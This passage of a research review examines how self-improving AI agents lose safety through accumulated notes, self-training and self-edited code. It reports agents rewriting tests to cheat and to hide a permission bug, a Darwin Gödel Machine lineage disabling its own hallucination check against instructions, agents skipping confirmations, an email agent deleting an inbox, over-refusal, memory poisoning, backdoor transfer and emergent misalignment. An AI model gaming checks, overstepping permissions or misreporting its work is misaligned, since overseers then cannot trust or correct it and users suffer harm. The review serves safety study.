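Claude's rise on BrowserART was only six tasks, which could be chance on its own, but chance is a poor explanation for a rise in all 21 figures. On BrowserART, the choice of model mattered more than the notes, since Claude with notes was still much safer than GPT-4o without them. In the household test, however, Claude had the highest rate both before and after accumulating notes.

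With ReasoningBank, which adds notes after every task, the rates rose early and stayed above their starting level. Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% in the longest run, which had more than 800 steps. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) warns that trends like this can mislead, because an agent without memory may also get worse if the tasks change over time. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by repeating the same safety test.

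Their results have other limits. All the tasks were simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o graded the safety tests, although Zhao and colleagues report that its grades correlated strongly with human grades. The household agents' standing instructions also encouraged them to attempt a goal even when necessary items were missing, and the published examples contain no safety rule.

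A later study removes some of these doubts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five other models, all small or inexpensive, with a safety instruction in place. The notes were "skills", which are written instructions for harmless procedures. On average, skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, each by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe share rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, but with skills it switched the microwave on despite recognising the danger.

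Zhang and colleagues also compared individual runs with and without skills. Of the 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 that were unsafe without skills became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but didn't finish the harmful task. An attack success rate would have missed these runs because it counts only finished tasks.

### Ruling out the longer prompt

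Notes make the prompt longer, and length alone can affect how a model behaves. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the notes with extra standing instructions of the same average length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART tasks without notes, 51% with ReasoningBank notes and 38% with the extra instructions. Across the five models in this comparison, the notes added 5 to 16 percentage points and the extra instructions added at most 3. The household results were noisier but in the same direction.

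One weakness is that the filler consisted of more instructions, which might have kept the model's attention on the rules. Zhang and colleagues used neutral descriptive text instead, and added a comparison with skills drawn at random from the same collection. The unsafe share averaged 43% with no added text, 39% with neutral text, 43% with random skills and 53% with skills that matched the request. Random skills therefore made no difference on average, but a better search for relevant notes could make an agent both more useful and less safe.

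Retrieving more notes can also make an agent less safe, even when each note is harmless. Household agents that retrieved seven or nine notes carried out dangerous instructions more often than those that retrieved one or three, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern on web tasks.

### A bias towards acting

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because notes from successful work teach an agent how to act but seldom when to refuse. In one of their examples, the agent is told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieves three notes containing sensible advice to activate key components, locate objects before moving them and break a task into steps. The agent cites each note in its plan, then finds the candle, lights it and shuts it in the cabinet. Nothing in the notes would have prompted it to consider the risk of fire.

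Three paid annotators examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose a main cause for each. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 45% of cases to notes about actions that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting things, 50% to general routines like "open, then place", and 5% to notes that had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly.

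In that last group, the agent had failed at a harmful task because it formatted its plan badly, not because it refused. When notes fix the format, they make the agent more capable rather than more willing. This explained between 18% and 39% of the cases in the household tests, with the highest share for Claude, so part of the measured loss of safety there is a gain in competence. The harm would be the same either way, but it might need a different remedy.

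Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with one model, Qwen3-30B. When they deleted the step-by-step procedures from the skills but kept the descriptions, the unsafe share fell by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark. Deleting only the descriptions had mixed effects. The agent was also 6 to 16 points safer with the raw logs of the original tasks than with skills distilled from them.

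### What refusal notes cost

Notes about refusing might offset any tendency of notes about acting to encourage action. Deployed agents will meet some harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks in with the harmless ones and controlled what the agent could record about them. When the agent stored only the harmful tasks it had completed, its attack success rate kept climbing. Storing refusals, with or without the completed tasks, held the rate down.

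But the agent then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as over-refusal, in which an agent turns down requests it should accept. The refund agent might record that it refused a refund because the name on the card didn't match the order, and then refuse a customer who changed her name when she married. In the household tests, storing both kinds of experience was a compromise, safer than storing only completed tasks and more useful than storing only refusals.

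Some of the lost usefulness may have a simpler cause. These agents retrieved only three notes at a time, so a note about a refusal could displace one that explained how to do the job. An experiment that gave refusal notes their own space in the prompt could separate the two explanations.

### Notes that reward a proxy

Most note-taking systems keep whatever led to success, as measured by a score. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual rule as keeping a strategy if r > δ, where r is the task score and δ is a threshold. This rule doesn't depend on how the agent got the score. If some strategies score well by cutting corners, they gradually fill the store, and the agent retrieves them more often.

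How much this happens in practice varies. Cheng and colleagues had agents collect notes from harmless tasks in science, maths, coding and tool use. As the notes accumulated, they scored the agents' trustworthiness, which combines safety, privacy, robustness, truthfulness and fairness where they apply. With ReasoningBank and GPT-5.2, the tool-use score fell from 0.76 to 0.58, mostly because privacy got worse, while the coding score hardly moved. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, the same model's science score rose from 0.71 to 0.78. These mixed results are a reason not to generalise from the uniform decline in Zhao and colleagues' table, though the two studies measured different things.

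*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with notes about software tests, where a passing test is a proxy for working code. The agents first did ten repairs in which the code was right and the test was out of date, so updating the test was correct. In their notes, they often recorded this as a general rule to leave the code alone and change any test that conflicts with it. They then worked on 348 tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without notes and 74% with them.

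The rise was 4 points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 19 for Opus 4.7, so within each family the newer model was more affected. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. This one exception doesn't show that the problem disappears with capability, and Fable 5 did respond badly to other notes. After users complained about careless feedback, its notes led it to report flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

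In a second experiment, a correct test failed because a permission check gave any unknown role an administrator's rights. The five Claude models hid this defect in 33 of 60 attempts with notes, usually by rewriting the test to expect the wrong answer, and in none of 15 attempts without notes. At the shop, an agent that had learned to update outdated tests might meet a failing yen test and change the expected refund from ¥5,000 to ¥50. The test would then pass despite the bug, and would fail once an engineer fixed the code.

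An agent may also repeat a shortcut simply because it remembers where to find it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the full history available and the answers in a hidden file. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so again. After the first time, the models no longer had to discover the file, so this result doesn't show that memory made them more willing to cheat. Two of the five models never cheated in this setting.

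### Records that turn into permissions

A harmless record can also become dangerous when an agent later treats it as something else. Chen and colleagues describe how an agent's observation can come to serve as evidence, then as an instruction, then as standing policy, and finally as authority to use a tool. The wording may hardly change along the way. If "The manager waived the receipt for order 5120" becomes "The manager waives receipts", a record of one event has turned into a policy, and an agent that reads it may stop asking for receipts.

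Liang and colleagues tested this with 20 low-stakes chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note, which the researchers loaded into new high-stakes sessions. In their illustration, the agent sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores but had about the same effect on everyday matters. They also led agents to skip checks they could have run without asking anyone. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose the problem and tested mostly Anthropic's models, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often deployed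 agents misbehave. But they show that the problem also occurs in newer models than those Zhao and colleagues used.

An agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, or it may read an accurate note and apply it too widely. The wording of the note matters even if the agent follows it exactly. Suppose a user allows the agent to skip a check in one situation, and skipping it in any other would be harmful. If the note leaves out that condition, the agent skips the check everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of later tasks that differ from the original situation.

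A judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the instruction they were based on. Agents that received the original conversation instead of a note usually did less harm, but they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of skills with raw logs is consistent with this. Rewriting tends to erase detail, and here it erases the condition that made the lesson safe.

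Preferences can spread in the same way. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user who was, for instance, impatient or careful with money, then gave them professional tasks where those traits shouldn't have mattered. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

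### False memories of permission

In these examples, someone gave permission for something smaller. An agent's memory can also record a permission that nobody gave, or keep one that someone has withdrawn. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduces a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure this. One model reads a company's messages and maintains a memory of who may do what. A second model sees only that memory and decides whether to carry out a request. A hidden ledger holds the correct permissions.

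In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later narrows this to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". Accounting categories don't grant permission, but the first model copies the category into its memory. When someone asks for $6,000 of reception refreshments, the second model decides the purchase is allowed and places the order.

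How the memory was built strongly affected how often the second model carried out unauthorised requests. The rate was at most 1.5% when the first model wrote structured records from the full history in one go. When the first model instead updated its records after each batch of messages, without rereading earlier ones, the rate was 11% in cybersecurity, 27% in procurement and 46% in finance. In finance, the memory wrongly showed 45.4% of unauthorised requests as permitted.

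When the memory contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the memory was corrected and the request stayed the same, the model took the same action in 1 of 390 trials. Replacing the second model with another hardly changed the results, so a more careful model wouldn't necessarily help if it has only the faulty record. Cerruti and colleagues deliberately put misleading statements in their synthetic cases, so 45.4% is far too high an estimate for an ordinary office. In a separate set of procurement histories, false permissions arose for only 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody repeated an outdated permission, and for 17.5% when two later messages repeated it.

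An agent's own log can also mislead it. When Cerruti and colleagues fed a line about each decision back into the history, the models created 171 permission records based only on those lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. In some cases, the models turned a line recording that the agent had declined a request into a permission. The main harm, however, was to legitimate work. The share of authorised requests that the agents carried out fell by 14 points, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

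Losing a restriction has the same effect as inventing a permission. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her email agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Cerruti and colleagues put the loss at over two hundred messages. According to Yue, whose account the programmer Willison reproduces on his weblog, the arrangement had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working text and lost the instruction to wait.

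### Notes planted by outsiders

These failures can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can exploit the same weakness. Agents read text from untrusted sources, such as customers' messages and web pages, and some of it may end up in the memory store. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) treats planted and accidental errors as two forms of the same problem, which it calls experience contamination. In both, the material keeps influencing the agent after the original source is gone.

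A planted note differs from an honest mistake because someone chose its content. The wrong explanation of the ¥50 refund would have cost the shop money at random, but a fraudster's false complaint could teach the agent a rule that pays the fraudster. The effect may also appear much later, in a session with a different customer, when nobody connects it with the original message. A filter for malicious text won't catch a false statement that sounds like an ordinary lesson.

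Recovering from an attack is harder than carrying one out. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful route is enough to show that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place where the planted material could become active again. If the refund agent has been reading a false note for a week, it may have written other notes that depend on it, and deleting the original will not remove them.

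## Agents that train their own weights

An agent that keeps its lessons in its weights doesn't have to retrieve them, but an engineer who suspects that one of the lessons is false can't search for it in written notes.

### The self-training loop

Self-training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes training material, such as worked answers, practice questions or instructions for its own training.
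2. A person, a program or a model scores or corrects the material.
3. A training program fine-tunes the model on the answers that scored well or the corrected ones.
4. The updated model returns to step 1.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies the loop without the second step. In simplified notation, with p for the model and D for the text it writes:

Dₜ ∼ pₜ₋₁

pₜ = Train(pₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

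No outside information enters these two lines, so one round's mistakes become the next round's training data. If the refund agent trained on its own payment logs in this way, it would make its mistake of dividing yen by 100 more consistently. Any extra training changes a model, so the study's design includes a second copy that trains for just as long on real text. The effect of the self-written text can be isolated only by comparing the two copies.

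### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL on the idea that a model may learn better from its own notes on a text than from the text itself, as students often do. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. The inner update works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications, which Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit.
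2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from memory, and GPT-4.1 compares its answers with reference answers.

The inner update is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the weights, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on examples. In the basic version, the reward r is 1 if the copy with weights θ′ does better than the model with weights θ, and 0 otherwise.

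The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits, and the researchers tested each one in three separate training runs. They then fine-tuned the model on the best self-edit for each passage. Self-edits with a reward of zero drop out of the calculation, so this form of reinforcement learning amounts to imitating the successful ones. The outer loop therefore teaches the model how to turn a passage into training material, not the content of the 50 passages.

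After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
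| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing, but training on implications the model wrote itself clearly helped. The outer loop added another 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 with all 200. SEAL's widely noted lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 is just 0.7 points in the first column, or about seven questions, which could be chance.

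In a second experiment, a one-billion-parameter model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After outer training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20% before. But the test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because this model could solve them with good settings, and a single fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight.

SEAL takes a lot of computation. One round on the passages took 750 training runs and about six hours on two H100 processors. SEAL also needs questions with known answers, which a shop would rarely have for each new document.

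In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a newer model write its own instructions for producing self-edits and choose some of the training settings. Its best accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instruction written by people. The model soon began proposing similar instructions. Showing it the best and worst earlier instructions helped for a while but could make its proposals even more alike.

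### Forgetting earlier updates

Because all lessons share the same weights, a new update can damage earlier lessons, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL's training rewards the model only for learning the new passage, not for retaining the old ones.

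One remedy is rehearsal. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) has the model generate questions and answers to practise alongside new material. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026) records the model's answers to inputs it wrote before the update, then uses them to decide how much of each weight's proposed change to apply. Nobody has checked these answers, so if the refund agent already misreads yen, the method could preserve the mistake.

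### Self-rewarding training and self-made tasks

Self-rewarding training needs no answer key, because the model judges its own answers and trains on those it prefers. Zweiger and colleagues point out that the model's current ability to judge limits the gains. Some related methods reward the answer that the model gives most often. If the refund agent usually divides yen by 100, these methods would reward that error.

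A judge's bias does more damage in self-training than in a single round of self-critique, because training builds it into the next model. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers update the judge using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

In self-play, the model helps create the tasks it trains on. If it mostly creates tasks it can already do, its weaknesses stay hidden. A program that checks the answers lets the model learn from tasks it gets wrong, but doesn't prevent it from choosing easy ones.

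*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short Lua programs and predicted each one's output four times. The Lua interpreter then ran each program to get the correct output. Programs that the model got wrong at least once went into a training pool, which grew from 300 to 900 and then 2,100 programs over three rounds. Each round trained a new set of extra weights on the whole pool, starting from the original model.

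Schröder ran the experiment four times. On a new exam with 2,340 programs, average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7% after the first round, then to 13.8% and 16.7%. The later gains were clearer, but the first round gained almost nothing, so the follow-up missed the criteria Schröder had registered in advance.

It is less clear whether the loop itself helped. When the original model proposed all 2,100 programs and trained on them once, it reached 14.6%, and the remaining 2.1-point difference was inconclusive. Most of the improvement seems to have come from more checked practice material. The loop brought no gain on tasks in real code repositories or for an agent with a 27-billion-parameter model.

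The designs give the model different amounts of control:

| Design | Training material | Score or correction | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The model writes it from passages that researchers chose | Questions with reference answers | Researchers stopped after two rounds |
| SEAL with self-written instructions | The model also decides what kind of material to write | Questions with reference answers | Researchers set the number of rounds |
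| Self-rewarding training | The model writes the answers | The model's own judgement | Developers usually decide |
| Schröder's experiment | The model writes programs on a set subject | The Lua interpreter | The researcher set three rounds |

### Why a small update can have wide effects

Many of these experiments train only a small set of extra weights, known as low-rank adapters (LoRA). In the smallest version, one layer of the model changes like this:

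W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is the layer's original weights, and a and b are two lists of numbers set by training. Because a·x is a single number, the adapter can only push the layer's output along one direction, b, by a larger or smaller amount for any input. If that direction corresponds to something general, such as the tone of an answer, the adapter can affect answers on many subjects.

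The training examples also may not show when a lesson applies. If all 500 refund records in a fine-tuning run were in yen, the correct rule and "never divide by 100" would fit them equally well. A model that learned the second rule would get dollar refunds wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of a narrow update with wide effects is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, with no indication that the code was insecure. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

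According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. When a user complained about her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. But it refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the training hadn't simply removed its refusals.

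Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't occur when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The result with educational code suggests that the misalignment depended on both the flaws in the code and the lack of a good reason for the assistant in the examples to give it to users.

People chose this data, so the experiment doesn't show that self-training agents become malicious. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to self-training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers it had written itself. This also produced broad misalignment, so a flawed reward can cause it without any malicious examples to copy. Models rewarded for cheating on real coding tasks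 didn't become broadly malicious, but they deceived users and undermined oversight more often.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data and models. Wang and colleagues found it after training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. Even when they mixed in correct examples, a dataset with 25% incorrect health advice caused mild misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) puts the rate at up to about 50% in some newer models. These rates are only roughly comparable because the studies used different questions and grading rules.

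A leading explanation is that models learn many personas from the text they first train on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues got similar results with four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening single features made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and the web pages most closely linked to these features included many stories about villains.

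These experiments are good evidence that such features can cause the behaviour, but they don't fully explain why training changes the model's whole character instead of just the code it writes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research arguing that the broad change is easier for the training procedure to find. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning causes it by wearing away earlier safety training.

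The effect may be harder to reverse than it first appeared, when Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it with 35 short training steps on secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also saw a model recover after about 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a study in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests, but prompts that resembled the original training data still brought it out. A developer therefore can't rely on a general test to show that a repair worked.

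### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Reading the training data isn't always enough to prevent such problems. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats.

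More consequential traits can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a more skilled teacher. Backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, also transferred in the study.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting with the same weights. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + ε. For a small ε, their outputs on any input differ by about Jε, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

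Δ = ηJᵀJε

where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's difference is ε·Δ = η|Jε|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers.

Researchers disagree about how much transfer depends on a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo, Qwen chose cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer can occur between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. It also found transfer without low-rank adapters, which contradicts the idea that they cause the whole effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using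 Text Optimization* (2026) may help reconcile these results. It reports that transfer is most consistent between versions of the same model, but can occur between different models when the training questions cover many subjects.

In self-training, teacher and student are normally versions of the same model, which makes it easier for the teacher's preferences to pass to the student. Suppose the refund agent is instructed to close complaints quickly while writing 500 training records. Even if every refund in the records is correct, the updated weights might still carry some of that preference for speed.

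### Inspecting and undoing a weight change

Sparse autoencoders make it easier to compare two sets of weights, because a direct comparison gives many numerical differences with no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues began with 2.1 million features, selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important of the ten became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before their behavioural tests found any problem.

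This could provide an early warning, but Wang and colleagues had an easy case because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that revealed it and were examining a short fine-tuning run. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the weight update, without access to the training data, to identify traits acquired through subliminal learning. Neither study shows that an engineer could list everything an agent has learned after months of self-training.

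Removing one lesson is harder than detecting it. Gong and colleagues note that features involved in refusing harmful requests interact and partly duplicate one another. A repair may therefore damage a useful skill or leave some of the unwanted behaviour in place.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the model's weights, and it lets a developer restore an earlier version exactly. Suppose the shop trains its agent once a week for ten weeks and bad data enters in week three. Restoring the week-two checkpoint removes the effects of the bad data, but it also discards what the agent learned in the seven good updates that followed. The shop also has to know which week the bad data entered, and the rollback won't repair other models that have already trained on the agent's output.

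The shop could instead keep all its training data, delete the bad records and retrain from the original model. Schröder's design makes this possible, but the new model may differ from the old one in other ways. When Schröder retrained one model on the same data with a different random seed, 144 of the 2,340 exam answers switched between right and wrong, although average accuracy stayed about the same. Adding data also had unpredictable effects. On an older exam, the third-round models got wrong between 14% and 30% of the questions that their predecessors had got right, even though they had trained on all the same programs and more. So after deleting one bad lesson, the shop would have to test the whole agent again.

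### Self-training in deployed systems

Reliable figures on deployed self-training are hard to find. Ren and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that self-improving agents were moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, but they included agents that change only their notes, tools or other scaffold components. The successful self-training experiments described here used models with one to eight billion parameters, and researchers set the tasks and the number of rounds. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, from August 2026, says that progress in agent systems still typically depends on manual design. Deployed agents that decide when and how to update their own weights were therefore probably still rare in late 2026.

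Training on text written by models is much more common. Developers use it at several stages of model development, and they also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. People usually choose the tasks and rewards, so this is ordinary training by Gao and colleagues' criterion. Such training can still cause emergent misalignment. The expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers the risk low for people using standard commercial models, but higher for organisations that fine-tune models or buy fine-tuned models from others. A shop that fine-tunes its refund agent on old logs is in the higher-risk group, even if an engineer starts every run.

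## Agents that rewrite their own code

Several research systems now repeatedly make changes like the yen patch to their own scaffolds without a programmer. Their weights stay fixed, so people can still read every change. But each new version also writes the next edit, so one change can make later ones better or worse.

### From proof to testing

The strictest form of this idea is still the Gödel machine, which needs a proof before every rewrite. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the machine starting code with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what it knows of its environment. The code also contains a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome, and a searcher that tries out proofs. The machine rewrites itself when the searcher proves this inequality:

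expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of keeping the old program and searching on

The value of not switching includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small improvement may not justify switching. The proof also covers rewrites of the searcher itself.

Practical systems do without the proof because nobody can supply the axioms. A programmer might prove that the yen patch computes the right amount from a correct currency list. To prove that the patch benefits the shop, the machine would also need a formal description of future orders, the payment company's exceptions, and how a model with billions of weights will respond to the changed program. Better theorem provers wouldn't solve this, because the proof would still depend on the accuracy of that description. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with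 a benchmark, and gives the example of a new testing tool, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiments its edits came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then goes through these steps 80 times:

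1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent produced so far.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks. Promising agents go on to more tasks, up to 200 in all.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a lower score than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

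The selection program gives each agent a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This keeps unpromising agents available for selection in case one of them leads to a better agent. In the run on SWE-bench Verified, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

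The share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate, because picking the best of many variants on one set of tasks inflates that variant's score on those tasks, a problem that also affects the SWE-bench figure.

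The changes were sensible and unremarkable. The agent learned to view specific lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
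| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, and the latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most informative about self-improvement because the original agent wrote every edit. The score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain came from trying many variants and keeping good ones. Letting improved agents write the edits added another 11 points. On Polyglot, the same change made a difference of five tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be pure chance, although the reduced versions may vary more.

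Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which had evolved with o3-mini doing the test tasks, led the original agent by only just over one percentage point with two Claude models. Such a small lead suggests that much of the Polyglot gain came from working around o3-mini's particular weaknesses, although Zhang and colleagues count the result as evidence that the improvements generalise.

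A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and newer models have since scored close to the maximum on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models may need less scaffolding for such tasks. The experiment is still useful evidence that an agent can improve its own code for dozens of rounds, with a program selecting what to keep.

### A perfect score without a repair

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM a different target. With very long inputs, the model sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it hadn't, and even made up the results. The researchers used three tasks to score each new agent, out of 2, on how well it prevented this.

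One lineage scored 2.0 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. The agent had changed its own code so that the check had nothing to detect, despite an instruction not to change that part. Another lineage scored 1.67 and did reduce the false reports, but a program that selected by score alone would have chosen the first.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding the code didn't prevent the gaming, because the check still relied on records that the agent's own code produced. The refund shop would have the same problem if it counted currency errors from a log that the agent could redesign. A count based on the payment company's records would be harder to game. The DGM keeps every code change, which let the researchers find out how the agent had earned its score.

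### Improving the method of improvement

The DGM favours parents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent doesn't necessarily produce good successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which followed in 2025, therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Ren and colleagues describe this measure, clade-level metaproductivity, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system draws a random value from the plausible range for each clade's success rate and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with 2 successes in 3 tests has a wider range than one with 12 in 20, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets more tests.

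The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true metaproductivity is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate this value from the descendants it has already tested. The selection rule improves the self-improvement process, but people designed it, not the agent.

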